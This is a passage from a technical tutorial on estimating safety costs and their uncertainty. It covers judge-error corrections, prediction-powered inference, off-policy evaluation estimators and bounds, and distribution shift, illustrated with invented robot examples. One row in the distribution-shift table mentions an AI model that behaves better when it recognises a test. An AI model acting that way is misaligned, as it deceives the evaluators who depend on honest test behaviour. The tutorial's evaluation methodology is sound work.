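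Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single set of error rates can make cost estimates less accurate. Suppose the robot team measures the classifier's errors on policy A, where false alarms are most common, and uses them to correct all five costs. The corrected cost of E is then 21.8, which is under the budget, although the raw figure of 28.2 was close to the true cost.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real data from two language models answering biology questions. One model was truly more accurate by 4.8 points, but raw scores from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which contains the true difference but is too wide to show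 which model is more accurate.

The separate corrections were so imprecise because the judge was poor. Each correction divides by the difference $h-f$, which was only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with an interval. However, similar values for both models do not prove that sharing a correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the gap in judge quality included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

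### Combining human labels with machine labels

The team may not need the judge at all. If humans label 200 randomly chosen outputs of the hypothetical assistant, the share they mark as harmful has a standard error of 0.99 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger standard error, 1.5 points, even though it used 250 human labels and 2,000 machine labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone for the same number of human labels. The judge must be very accurate when harm is rare. With a true harm rate of 2% and equal accuracy on harmful and harmless outputs, it must be right slightly more than 98% of the time, even with unlimited machine labels. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition for that task, though one did on an easier benchmark.

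*Prediction-powered inference* uses the judge differently. Humans label a random sample of $m$ outputs from the policy under test, and the judge scores both that sample and $n$ further outputs. The estimate starts from the average human label and adjusts it using the judge's scores:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{human}}+\lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{large}}-\bar J_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

Here $\bar J_{\text{large}}$ and $\bar J_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares of outputs that the judge flags in the larger set of $n$ outputs and in the human-labelled sample. Suppose humans find harm in 2.5% of the sample, while the judge flags 6% of the sample but only 4.7% of the larger set. The sample probably has a higher share of harmful outputs than the larger set, so the estimate should be lower than 2.5%. With $\lambda=0.34$, it is 2.1%.

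The judge's bias cancels because it affects both flag rates equally. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the value that minimises the variance. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give the following results for the invented judge.

| Method (invented judge, 2,000 machine labels where used) | Human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
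|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 200 harmless, 50 harmful | 1.5 |
| Human labels alone | 200 random | 0.99 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda=1$ | 200 random | 1.33 |
| PPI++, $\lambda=0.34$ | 200 random | 0.83 |

Using the judge without tuning is worse than ignoring it, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. With the best $\lambda$, the variance is

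$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine labels. For this judge, $\rho$ is about 0.57. The gain is equivalent to 85 extra human labels, and unlimited machine scoring would only reduce the standard error from 0.83 to 0.81. A judge that caught 98% of harms and flagged 0.2% of harmless outputs would reduce it to 0.43, as good as about 1,000 human labels. So the method helps when the judge is accurate and human labels are expensive. Many judges are not that accurate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time.

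The human-labelled sample also has to represent the policy's outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the original method becomes biased if harm is more common in the labelled sample than in the test set, whereas Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the judge's error rates are unchanged. A team that sends only suspicious outputs to human raters would break this condition unless it reweighted the results. Each policy on the curve needs its own human labels, so five policies need 1,000 labels instead of 200. The extra labelling seems worthwhile near the budget, since sharing error rates between policies allowed E to pass.

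None of this removes errors made by the human raters. If they wrongly mark 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, a true rate of 2% looks like about 3%. Raters may also copy the judge. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards that verdict. Scoring errors can also go uncounted in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) places an upper confidence limit on a learned cost model's average score, but the limit doesn't cover errors in the cost model itself.

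### Error bars for language-model scores

Sampling error remains even with a perfect judge. Language-model tests often understate it in the same way as studies that pool the episodes of several training runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply standard statistical methods to these tests and includes a recommendation for grouped data, such as several answers to the same prompt.

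If the 2,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 200 prompts, some prompts will produce harmful answers much more often than others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for the increase in variance with groups of size $k$ and a correlation of $\rho$ within groups:

$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho\,(k-1).$$

If the correlation were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the variance would be 3.7 times larger, and the 2,000 outputs would give only as much precision as about 540 independent ones. The remedy is to use one average per prompt, just as the remedy for training runs is to use one average per seed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

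Repeated answers are still useful, especially for comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between answers to one question from the variation between questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models that each score about 50% must be 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis treats their results as unrelated. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that variation between answers was usually the larger source of noise in such paired comparisons. This may not hold for harm, since a few prompts could account for most of the harmful outputs, in which case the team would need more prompts.

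*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare harms, even a few hundred may be too few. If humans find four harmful outputs in 200, the normal interval is 0.1% to 3.9%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution, is 0.5% to 5.0%. A team that requires the upper bound to be below 4% would pass the assistant using the normal interval but reject it using the exact one. PPI++ has the same weakness here, because the team would have to choose $\lambda$ from about four harmful examples.

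### Published safety–helpfulness curves

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) plots a curve for a system that switches between a model that picks the more helpful of two replies and a rule that picks the less harmful one. The 3,552 examples come from a public dataset, and in each one the more helpful reply was also the more harmful. Helpfulness is the share of choices that match the reply human annotators found more helpful, and harm is the extra severity of the chosen reply over the safer one. Each point's error bar extends one standard deviation either side of the mean over 30 trials. Dividing the bars by √30 would give standard errors only if the trials were independent, which they aren't if they reuse the same examples. The bars also leave out any error in the dataset's severity labels.

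*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) shows that a curve can have proper intervals. It reports pointwise intervals for its curves of the tradeoff between accuracy and the length of a model's reasoning. For its main summary measures, it resamples questions and reasoning traces together 10,000 times but keeps the labels fixed, so those intervals leave out labelling error. Building a safety curve this way would also require resampling the judge's error rates.

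*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises its tradeoff with a single number, an $R^2$ of 0.77. Safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across all its training configurations, and no configuration clearly improved both. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it is a poor measure of scoring error. A judge with the same error rates for every configuration would change the slope of the line, and therefore how much helpfulness appears to be lost for each gain in safety, without changing the $R^2$.

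## Estimating the curve from data collected by another policy

A team that measures a policy's harm by running the policy causes that harm. In the invented robot example, 100 test episodes of policy E cause about 2,900 units of harm, compared with 1,400 for policy B. If the harm falls on patients or other road users, the team may not be allowed to run the test.

Off-policy evaluation avoids this by using episodes recorded under one policy (the logging policy) to estimate how another (the target policy) would perform. A team can also apply a new definition of cost to an old log. For example, Le and colleagues took data from a policy that only tried to reach the goal in FrozenLake, a small grid world, and added a cost for stepping into a hole. All the methods in this section assume that the environment stays the same between logging and deployment.

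### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights the logged episodes so that they resemble episodes of the target policy. An episode that the target policy would produce twice as often as the logging policy counts double. If $\pi$ is the target policy, $\pi_b$ the logging policy and $C_i$ the total cost of episode $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_C(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,C_i,\qquad W_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

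The estimate is unbiased if the team knows the logging policy's action probabilities and the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take. The team doesn't need to know the probabilities of the environment's responses to those actions, because they are the same under both policies and cancel.

However, its variance can be enormous because the weight is a product over all the steps. Suppose the robot drives either fast or slowly at each step, and the logging policy drives fast half the time while the target policy drives fast about 66% of the time. The squared ratio of their probabilities then averages 1.1 per step, and its product over 100 steps averages $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

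The *effective sample size* converts this into a number of episodes. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, give the usual formula, which is equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}.$$

With 100,000 logged episodes, this is about 7. The team would learn roughly as much from seven live episodes of the target policy.

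An average squared ratio of 1.1 per step is not unusually high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests estimators on a simulated programme of family visits, where the target policy concentrates visits on the families in greatest need. The published probabilities give averages between 1.06 and 1.64, depending on the family's state. Over 64 steps, the longest horizon in the simulation, even the lowest average compounds to almost 50.

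The errors are also lopsided. In the robot example the weights average 1, but an episode with 50 fast steps has a weight of about 0.005. An episode with 70 fast steps has a weight of roughly 2,500, but the logging policy produces 70 or more fast steps in only about four of every 100,000 episodes. Most logs contain too few of these episodes, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, note this tendency and consider underestimation the safer error because they want a lower bound on reward. Underestimating cost is more dangerous, because it makes the policy look safer than it is. A simple remedy is to estimate the unused cost, $100-C_i$, so that an underestimate makes the policy look more harmful than it is.

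*Per-decision importance sampling* reduces the variance by noting that an action cannot affect costs that came before it. It weights each step's cost using only the actions up to that step:

$$\hat J_C(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{i,t}\,c_{i,t},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

In the same example, the squared weight averages 2.6 at step 10 and 117 at step 50, but rises to 13,800 by step 100. This approach therefore works well if most harm happens early in an episode, but helps much less if harm builds up towards the end.

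*Weighted*, or self-normalised, importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed costs and usually reduces the variance a lot, but it adds bias. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the cost of that episode, so it estimates the logging policy's value. Hanna and colleagues explain that the estimate moves from the logging policy's value towards the target policy's as data accumulate. A risky policy evaluated on a small log from a cautious one will therefore tend to look too safe.

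All of these variants fail when the target policy is deterministic and episodes are long. Any logged episode that departs from the target policy even once has a weight of zero. A logging policy that picks between two actions at random would match the target policy for 100 steps about once in $10^{30}$ episodes.

### Errors grow with distance from the log

Estimating the whole curve from one log gives good estimates near the logging policy and poor ones further away. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, policy B collected 10,000 episodes, and the five policies differ only in how often they drive fast. The last column roughly approximates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of 20 by the square root of the effective sample size.

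| Policy (invented) | Fast steps | Average squared ratio per step | Average squared weight over 100 steps | Effective sample size | Rough standard error of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 1.01 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 0.3 |
| B (logging policy) | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| C | 55% | 1.01 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 0.3 |
| D | 60% | 1.04 | 50 | 198 | 1.4 |
| E | 65% | 1.09 | 5,500 | 2 | 15 |

The log is better for judging D than 100 live episodes, which gave a standard error of 2, but it is nearly useless for judging E. Logs usually come from policies that someone considered safe enough to run, so the estimates are worst at high budgets, where a mistake would do the most harm.

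The errors for different policies are also correlated, because every estimate reuses the same episodes. The weights for C and D have a correlation of 0.68, and those for D and E 0.65. If the fast episodes in the log happened to contain few collisions, C, D and E would all look safer than they are, and the curve could still have a plausible shape. A and C lie on opposite sides of the logging policy, and their weights have a correlation of −0.37. The correlation between C and D reduces the error in the slope between them by less than correlation did when the team tested two policies on the same live episodes. D's error is about four times as large as C's, so most of it remains after subtraction.

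In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied how reliable the effective sample size is as a warning in a one-step decision about which people to treat when a budget covers only a fixed share of them. Across different logging policies, a low effective sample size predicted large errors fairly well. The measure was weak at ranking candidate policies within a single log, which is what someone drawing a curve would want it for. I would distrust an estimate with an effective sample size as tiny as E's, but I would not read much into the difference between 3,700 and 3,000.

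Li also examined policies that are trained and evaluated on the same log. Such a policy can exploit chance patterns in the log, which makes it look better than it is. Fitting the outcome model on separate data increased this bias. Scoring each policy only on data not used to train it reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in simulations with known effects. However, the resulting estimate applies to the training procedure, not to the final policy trained on the whole log.

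### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced for checking constraints, avoids the product of ratios. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. Starting from an arbitrary $Q_0$, it repeats a regression on the logged steps:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-\big[c_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',\pi(s_i'))\big]\Big)^2.$$

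Here $n$ is the number of logged steps, $s_i'$ is the state that followed step $i$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $F$ is the set of functions the regression can represent, such as neural networks of a given size. The first regression predicts the cost of one step, the second predicts the cost of two steps, and so on. The cost estimate is the average of the final $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over starting states. If the target policy randomises, the regression uses the average of $Q_{k-1}$ over the policy's actions.

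FQE works with deterministic target policies and doesn't need the logging probabilities. It still needs the log to cover the states and actions that the target policy would visit, since otherwise the regression has to extrapolate. $F$ must also be rich enough to represent the result of each regression step. Le and colleagues prove that after many repetitions, with high probability,

$$\big|\hat J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\beta}\,\big(2d_F+\varepsilon\big),$$

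where $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows as coverage gets worse, $d_F$ is the worst misfit caused by the limits of $F$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first fraction is about 1,000. A misfit of only 0.001 could therefore put the estimate wrong by 2 units, even with ideal coverage and unlimited data. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. But Le and colleagues acknowledge that the misfit generally can't be estimated, so a team can get a stable and precise FQE estimate without any indication that it is wrong.

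A *learned model* has similar strengths and weaknesses. The team fits a simulator to the log, runs the target policy in it, and averages the simulated costs. Small errors in each simulated step can compound over an episode.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from an FQE or model-based estimate and uses importance weights to correct it:

$$\hat J_C(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_{i,1})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{i,t}\big(c_{i,t}+\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big].$$

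$\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions, and it is zero after the last step. The term in the inner brackets is the prediction error at one step. These errors average to zero if $\hat Q$ is right, so the weights then hardly matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes any bias in $\hat Q$. *PERRY* (2025), which presents a method for computing intervals, describes this type of estimator as having favourable guarantees when either $\hat Q$ or the weights are inaccurate.

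Usually both are somewhat wrong. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) analyses a version that replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio for how often each policy visits a state and action. The remaining bias then depends on the error in $\hat Q$ multiplied by the error in the ratio, so it is very small when both errors are small but may not be when both are large. Visit ratios also avoid the rapid growth in variance, but the team has to estimate them, which introduces its own bias.

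With the product form above, the variance can still become very large. The weights multiply only the prediction errors instead of the whole cost, which helps a lot if $\hat Q$ is accurate. But when outcomes are random, even a perfect $\hat Q$ leaves prediction errors at individual steps, and a weight of 2,500 magnifies them.

### Comparisons between the estimators

Le and colleagues compared FQE with three importance-based methods for estimating constraint costs: per-decision importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and its weighted version. They tested one target policy in each of two environments, repeating the estimates 30 times on random subsets of 10% to 100% of the log. On FrozenLake, with 5,000 logged episodes on an 8×8 grid, FQE performed about as well as the two doubly robust methods. On CarRacing, where a policy drives from raw images for up to 1,000 steps, FQE was clearly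 more accurate. This was good evidence in 2019 that importance weights work poorly for long episodes, but it covers only one policy per environment, and Le and colleagues were testing a method they had invented.

A newer paper, *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025), reports contrary results from tests of reward estimators on five simulated control tasks, with target policies of varying ability. FQE had a larger error than plain importance sampling on four of the five tasks, and than doubly robust estimation on four. The paper's own method, also called STITCH-OPE, generates short stretches of artificial behaviour that resemble the target policy's and joins them into full episodes. It did best in 11 of 15 comparisons of error, ranking and choice of the best policy.

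They also varied the episode length on Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot. The figures below are logarithms of the typical error, so a more negative number means a more accurate estimate.

| Steps per episode | FQE | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Learned model | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −2.23 | −3.49 | −3.82 | −3.66 | −4.34 |
| 256 | −1.36 | −2.45 | −2.04 | −2.98 | −3.19 |
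| 512 | −0.99 | −1.65 | −1.19 | −2.17 | −2.65 |
| 1,000 | −0.69 | −1.14 | −0.81 | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Every method gets worse as episodes get longer. Importance sampling drops from second to fourth, as the theory suggests, but FQE comes last at every length. The two studies used different tasks, policies and implementations, and Goli and colleagues evaluated reward, which is often easier to predict than rare harm. I don't think either study settles which estimator to use for a safety constraint.

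An estimator with a lower error can still rank policies less accurately. On Acrobot, a task with a two-link pendulum, importance sampling had a smaller error than FQE, but FQE ranked the policies better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.52. Someone who only wants the best policy might prefer FQE there, but meeting a fixed safety budget requires an accurate estimate of the cost.

In Li's one-step tests, doubly robust estimation was the most stable choice. Importance sampling failed in 6.3% of settings with the true logging probabilities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, while doubly robust estimation was almost unaffected by the change. When the model of the logging policy was poor, the effective sample size became misleading because low values tended to accompany accurate estimates. Li's logs were synthetic and no weight could exceed 50, so results could be considerably worse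 for long episodes.

Researchers often report results from several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) evaluates treatment policies with a learned model, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimation. Large disagreement between the estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all four methods use the same logged data. Where possible, a better check is to apply the estimators to a policy whose cost the team has already measured in live tests.

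*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation "highly unstable" and proposes a way to train policies under cost limits without it. This removes one source of error from training, but the finished policy still has to be checked against those limits.

### High-confidence bounds

A point estimate with an unknown error is a poor basis for deployment, so several methods produce a bound that should hold with a stated probability, such as 95%. For a safety budget, the relevant one is an upper bound on cost. (Rules that use it to accept or reject a policy belong to certification.)

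*Concentration inequalities* give bounds that hold for any sample size if their assumptions are true. With raw importance weights, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound too wide to be useful, since the largest possible weight in the robot example is over 800 billion. A team can cap the weights and estimate the unused cost, because a cap can only lower that estimate and so errs on the safe side. If the team caps every weight at 50, 10,000 logged episodes give a margin of 61 units for policy D, five times the margin of 12.2 from 100 live episodes. Thomas and colleagues (2015) developed a tighter inequality for importance-weighted returns. Hanna and colleagues recommend it when safety needs a strict guarantee, but say it requires too much data for fields such as robotics.

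*Bootstrap bounds*, computed by resampling the logged episodes, need less data but give up the strict guarantee. According to Hanna and colleagues, bootstrapping importance-weighted returns takes about a tenth as much data as using concentration inequalities. They call these bounds "semi-safe" because resampling cannot reveal a rare, high-weight episode missing from the log.

Hanna and colleagues reduce the data requirement further by bootstrapping with learned models. One of their methods fits a new model to each resampled log and simulates the target policy in that model. The other uses a learned model inside a weighted doubly robust estimator. On two simulated tasks, both methods gave tighter bounds than importance sampling for the same amount of data. Their error rates were close to or below the intended 5% except when data were extremely scarce.

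The model can introduce bias. When they deliberately used the wrong kind of model on a task with cliffs, the purely model-based bound converged to the wrong value. The bound was too cautious in this case, but they warn that a bias in the other direction would make the method unsafe. The doubly robust version avoids this bias with enough data. With a small log, its estimate is biased towards the logging policy's value, which again makes a risky policy look safer than it is.

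*Kernel-based bounds* don't use importance weights, so they need no logging probabilities and avoid the product of ratios. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) builds its bounds on a consistency condition that the true $Q$ must satisfy: the expected future cost now equals the cost of the next step plus the expected future cost after it. The method considers all functions in a chosen class that satisfy this condition closely enough on the logged data, and the upper bound is the highest cost that any of them implies. The true $Q$ has to belong to the chosen class, or the interval may be invalid. A larger class is more likely to contain it but gives a wider interval.

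Bounds can also change which policy a team picks. Kuzborskij and colleagues choose the policy with the highest lower bound on reward instead of the highest estimate, so a policy with little support in the log can't be chosen just because one heavily weighted episode happened to have a high reward. Their bound did better than the alternatives in their experiments, but it covers only one-step decisions and requires known logging probabilities.

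### Evaluating several policies together

If a team can collect new data, it can save many episodes by planning the tests for all the policies at once. Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, note that separate evaluations of $K$ policies need $K$ times as much data as one. Their algorithm, CAESAR, first makes rough estimates of how often each policy $\pi^k$ visits each state and action at step $h$, written $d_h^{k}(s,a)$. It then looks for the sampling distribution $\mu_h$ that makes the worst-covered policy as easy to evaluate as possible:

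$$\mu_h^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\;\max_{k}\;\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{k}(s,a)^2}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The sum plays the same role as the average squared weight, and equals 1 when a team evaluates a single policy on its own data. Suppose five policies behave the same way in 80% of their visits, and each spends the other 20% in situations the rest never reach. The best shared distribution gives a value of 1.56 for every policy. Not counting the first phase, the team needs about 1.6 times as much data as for one policy, instead of five times. If the policies had nothing in common, the team would still need five times as much.

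CAESAR has to run policies to collect its data, so it suits a simulator or a protected test site better than a setting where a risky policy could cause real harm. With a fixed log, evaluating a sixth policy requires no extra data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the log covers the actions that policy would take.

### The mean cost and the cost of one episode

Conformal prediction produces an interval for the outcome of a single new case. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) adapts it to logged data. The method measures how far the total reward of each logged episode falls from a prediction, then reweights these distances towards the target policy. This gives an interval wide enough to contain the total reward of one new episode with, say, 90% probability. The same approach would work for cost.

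An interval for the next episode's cost can differ greatly from one for the policy's mean cost. For D, the 95% interval for the mean is 24 ± 3.9 after 100 live episodes, and it would narrow to ± 0.4 after 10,000. If costs were roughly normal, the interval for the next episode would run from 0 to about 63 in both cases, because costs vary from episode to episode. An operator can use the next-episode interval to prepare for a high-cost trip, but it doesn't show whether D meets a budget on expected cost.

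The guarantee requires correct weights but no model of the distribution of outcomes. Each weight here is the ratio of the probabilities of the episode's total under the two policies, so the team normally has to estimate it. Foffano and colleagues show that coverage can fall by up to half the average absolute error in the weights, so an average error of 0.1 could reduce 90% coverage to 85%. The intervals also become wide when the policies are very different.

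### Unrecorded causes of past decisions

All these methods can fail if the log omits something that influenced both the logged decisions and the harm. Suppose, in another invented example, that human supervisors chose the robot's speed and the log doesn't record whether the floor was wet. A fifth of trips were on wet floors. Supervisors chose the slow speed on 90% of wet trips and 30% of dry ones. On wet floors, the robot collides on 20% of fast trips and 10% of slow ones. On dry floors, it collides on 4% of fast trips and 2% of slow ones.

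| Invented example | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| True collision rate | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Collision rate among logged trips at that speed | 4.6% | 5.4% |

Driving fast is twice as dangerous, but it looks safer in the log because supervisors mostly avoided it on wet floors. FQE and a learned model would reproduce the second row, and importance sampling would too if the team estimated the logging probabilities from the recorded data. Doubly robust estimation would have the same bias because both of its components leave out whether the floor was wet, and a longer log wouldn't remove it.

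This problem could arise in the medical study mentioned above, which has to estimate the clinicians' policy from their recorded decisions. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a learned model may be the only way to get an interval when the logging policy is unknown. Such a model doesn't need the missing probabilities, but it can still be wrong about cause and effect if it is fitted to incomplete records.

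Importance sampling gives the right answer if the log contains the true probability of each decision when it was made, including any effect of the wet floor. The few fast trips on wet floors then get a weight of 10, and the estimate for driving fast returns to 7.2%. A software policy can save these probabilities automatically, but a human supervisor usually can't supply them. If people made the old decisions, the team could randomise a limited number of new ones within a range it already considers safe, and compare the results with the estimates from the log.

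## Differences between test conditions and deployment

If the team in the invented robot example tested policy C for 10,000 episodes, the 95% interval for its cost would be about 19 ± 0.4. That interval describes cost at the test site. If the team then deployed the robot in busier warehouses, where C's true cost is 26.5, the interval would be wrong, and as with any bias, more episodes at the same site wouldn't correct it. This difference between test and deployment conditions is called distribution shift. It can arise in four ways, and the existing test data help much more with some than with others.

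| What changes | Example | Use of the existing test data |
|---|---|---|
| The situations the system meets | The new warehouses are more crowded | Reweight the episodes, if some test floors were crowded |
| How the environment responds | Worn tyres lengthen the braking distance | Bound the effect, or run new tests with altered physics |
| What counts as harm | A new rule bans driving on a marked walkway | Score the recorded episodes again, if the log shows where the robot drove |
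| The system's own behaviour | An AI model behaves better because it recognises a test | Very little |

### Reweighting for a different mix of situations

Let $x$ describe the situation in an episode, for instance how crowded the floor is. If a situation has frequency $p(x)$ in the test and $q(x)$ in deployment, the team can estimate the deployment cost by weighting each test episode by the ratio of the two:

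$$\hat J_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,C_i.$$

The formula resembles importance sampling for a changed policy, but it weights each episode by a single ratio instead of a product of ratios over all its steps, so the variance is usually much smaller. To use it, the team needs to know how common each situation will be in deployment, and each situation must be as harmful there as it was in the test.

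Gupta and Rothenhäusler study shifts of this kind in *The s-value* (2021). They let the distribution of some variables change, hold fixed the conditional distribution of the other variables given those, and ask how large a change would reverse the sign of an estimate. One use is to find the variables that matter most and collect more data on those. For the robot, that could mean counting the people in the new warehouses, which takes much less work than running 100 more episodes there.

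Suppose that 20% of the test floors were crowded and 50% of the deployment floors will be. In the table, the costs are treated as true values and the rewards are assumed to stay the same.

| Policy (invented) | Reward | Cost on quiet floors | Cost on crowded floors | Mean cost in the test | Mean cost in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 10.5 |
| B | 14 | 11 | 26 | 14 | 18.5 |
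| C | 17 | 14 | 39 | 19 | 26.5 |
| D | 19 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| E | 20 | 25 | 45 | 29 | 35 |

The cost increases range from 0 to 7.5, because D slows down near people and C doesn't. C now has a higher cost and lower performance than D, so it is no longer on the curve. A team that expected a shift and tightened its budget from 25 to 20 would have been prepared if every cost had risen by 5. Here, it would have picked C over D, even though D meets the budget of 25 in deployment and C exceeds it.

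Reweighting would reveal this but make the estimates less precise. Crowded episodes get a weight of 2.5 and quiet ones 0.625, so the average squared weight is 1.56 and 100 test episodes have an effective sample size of about 64. The standard error of each cost rises from 2 to roughly 2.5. If only 2% of the test floors had been crowded, those episodes would get a weight of 25, the effective sample size would fall to 8, and the standard error would be about 7. If the test had included no crowded floors, there would be no crowded episodes to reweight.

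### How much shift a margin covers

A worst-case bound doesn't require the team to know what will change, only how much. The usual measure is the total variation distance, $e$, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn the test distribution of episodes into the deployment distribution. At worst, that share moves from episodes with the lowest possible cost to episodes with the highest. If costs span a range of $B$, then

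$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}[C]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[C]+e\,B.$$

In the robot example, $B$ is 100 and C's one-sided 95% upper bound is 22.3, which is 2.7 units below the budget of 25. A shift above 2.7% can therefore put C over budget. B has an upper bound of 17.3 and tolerates a shift of up to 7.7%. D and E tolerate no shift, since their upper bounds already exceed the budget.

Such bounds may be too loose to use. When the share of crowded floors rises from 20% to 50%, a shift of 30 percentage points, the bound allows every policy's cost to rise by 30 units. That would rule out even A, whose cost actually rises by 1.5, so a team that chose policies this way would probably deploy nothing.

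The team can calculate how much shift each policy's margin covers and then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible, so it doesn't have to guess a value of $e$. Extra knowledge also tightens the bound. For example, the team may be confident that most episodes will be like those in the test and that only a share will be of some new kind. It may also know that the average cost of the new kind can't exceed 60, perhaps because the robot has a speed limiter.

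| Policy (invented) | Tolerated shift of any kind | Tolerated share of new episodes, each costing up to 100 | Tolerated share of new episodes, averaging at most 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.7% | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| B | 7.7% | 9.3% | 18.1% |
| C | 2.7% | 3.5% | 7.2% |

The reply seems to work for comparing policies, but it doesn't show that C is safe to deploy. Someone still has to judge whether 7.2% of episodes could be of a new kind, and that can't be determined from the test data.

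Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, use this reading of the bound to define a system's *stability* as the size of the smallest shift that raises its mean cost to a threshold $y$. They argue that engineers find it easier to name an unacceptable cost than a plausible amount of shift. They compare this approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which people found credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden cause could explain it away. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also contrasts stability measures with methods that need the size of the shift in advance, and calls stability measures more intuitive.

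Namkoong and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more often an episode occurs in deployment than in the test. The smallest harmful shift then has a convenient form:

$$I_y=\inf_{Q}\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ge y\big\}=\sup_{\eta}\big\{\eta\,y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\eta C}]\big\}.$$

$P$ is the test distribution and $Q$ is any alternative. To estimate the right-hand side, the team only needs to average $e^{\eta C}$ over its test episodes and search over the single number $\eta$. The shift at the minimizing $\eta$ multiplies each episode's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta C}$, so episodes with the highest $C$ increase by the largest factor.

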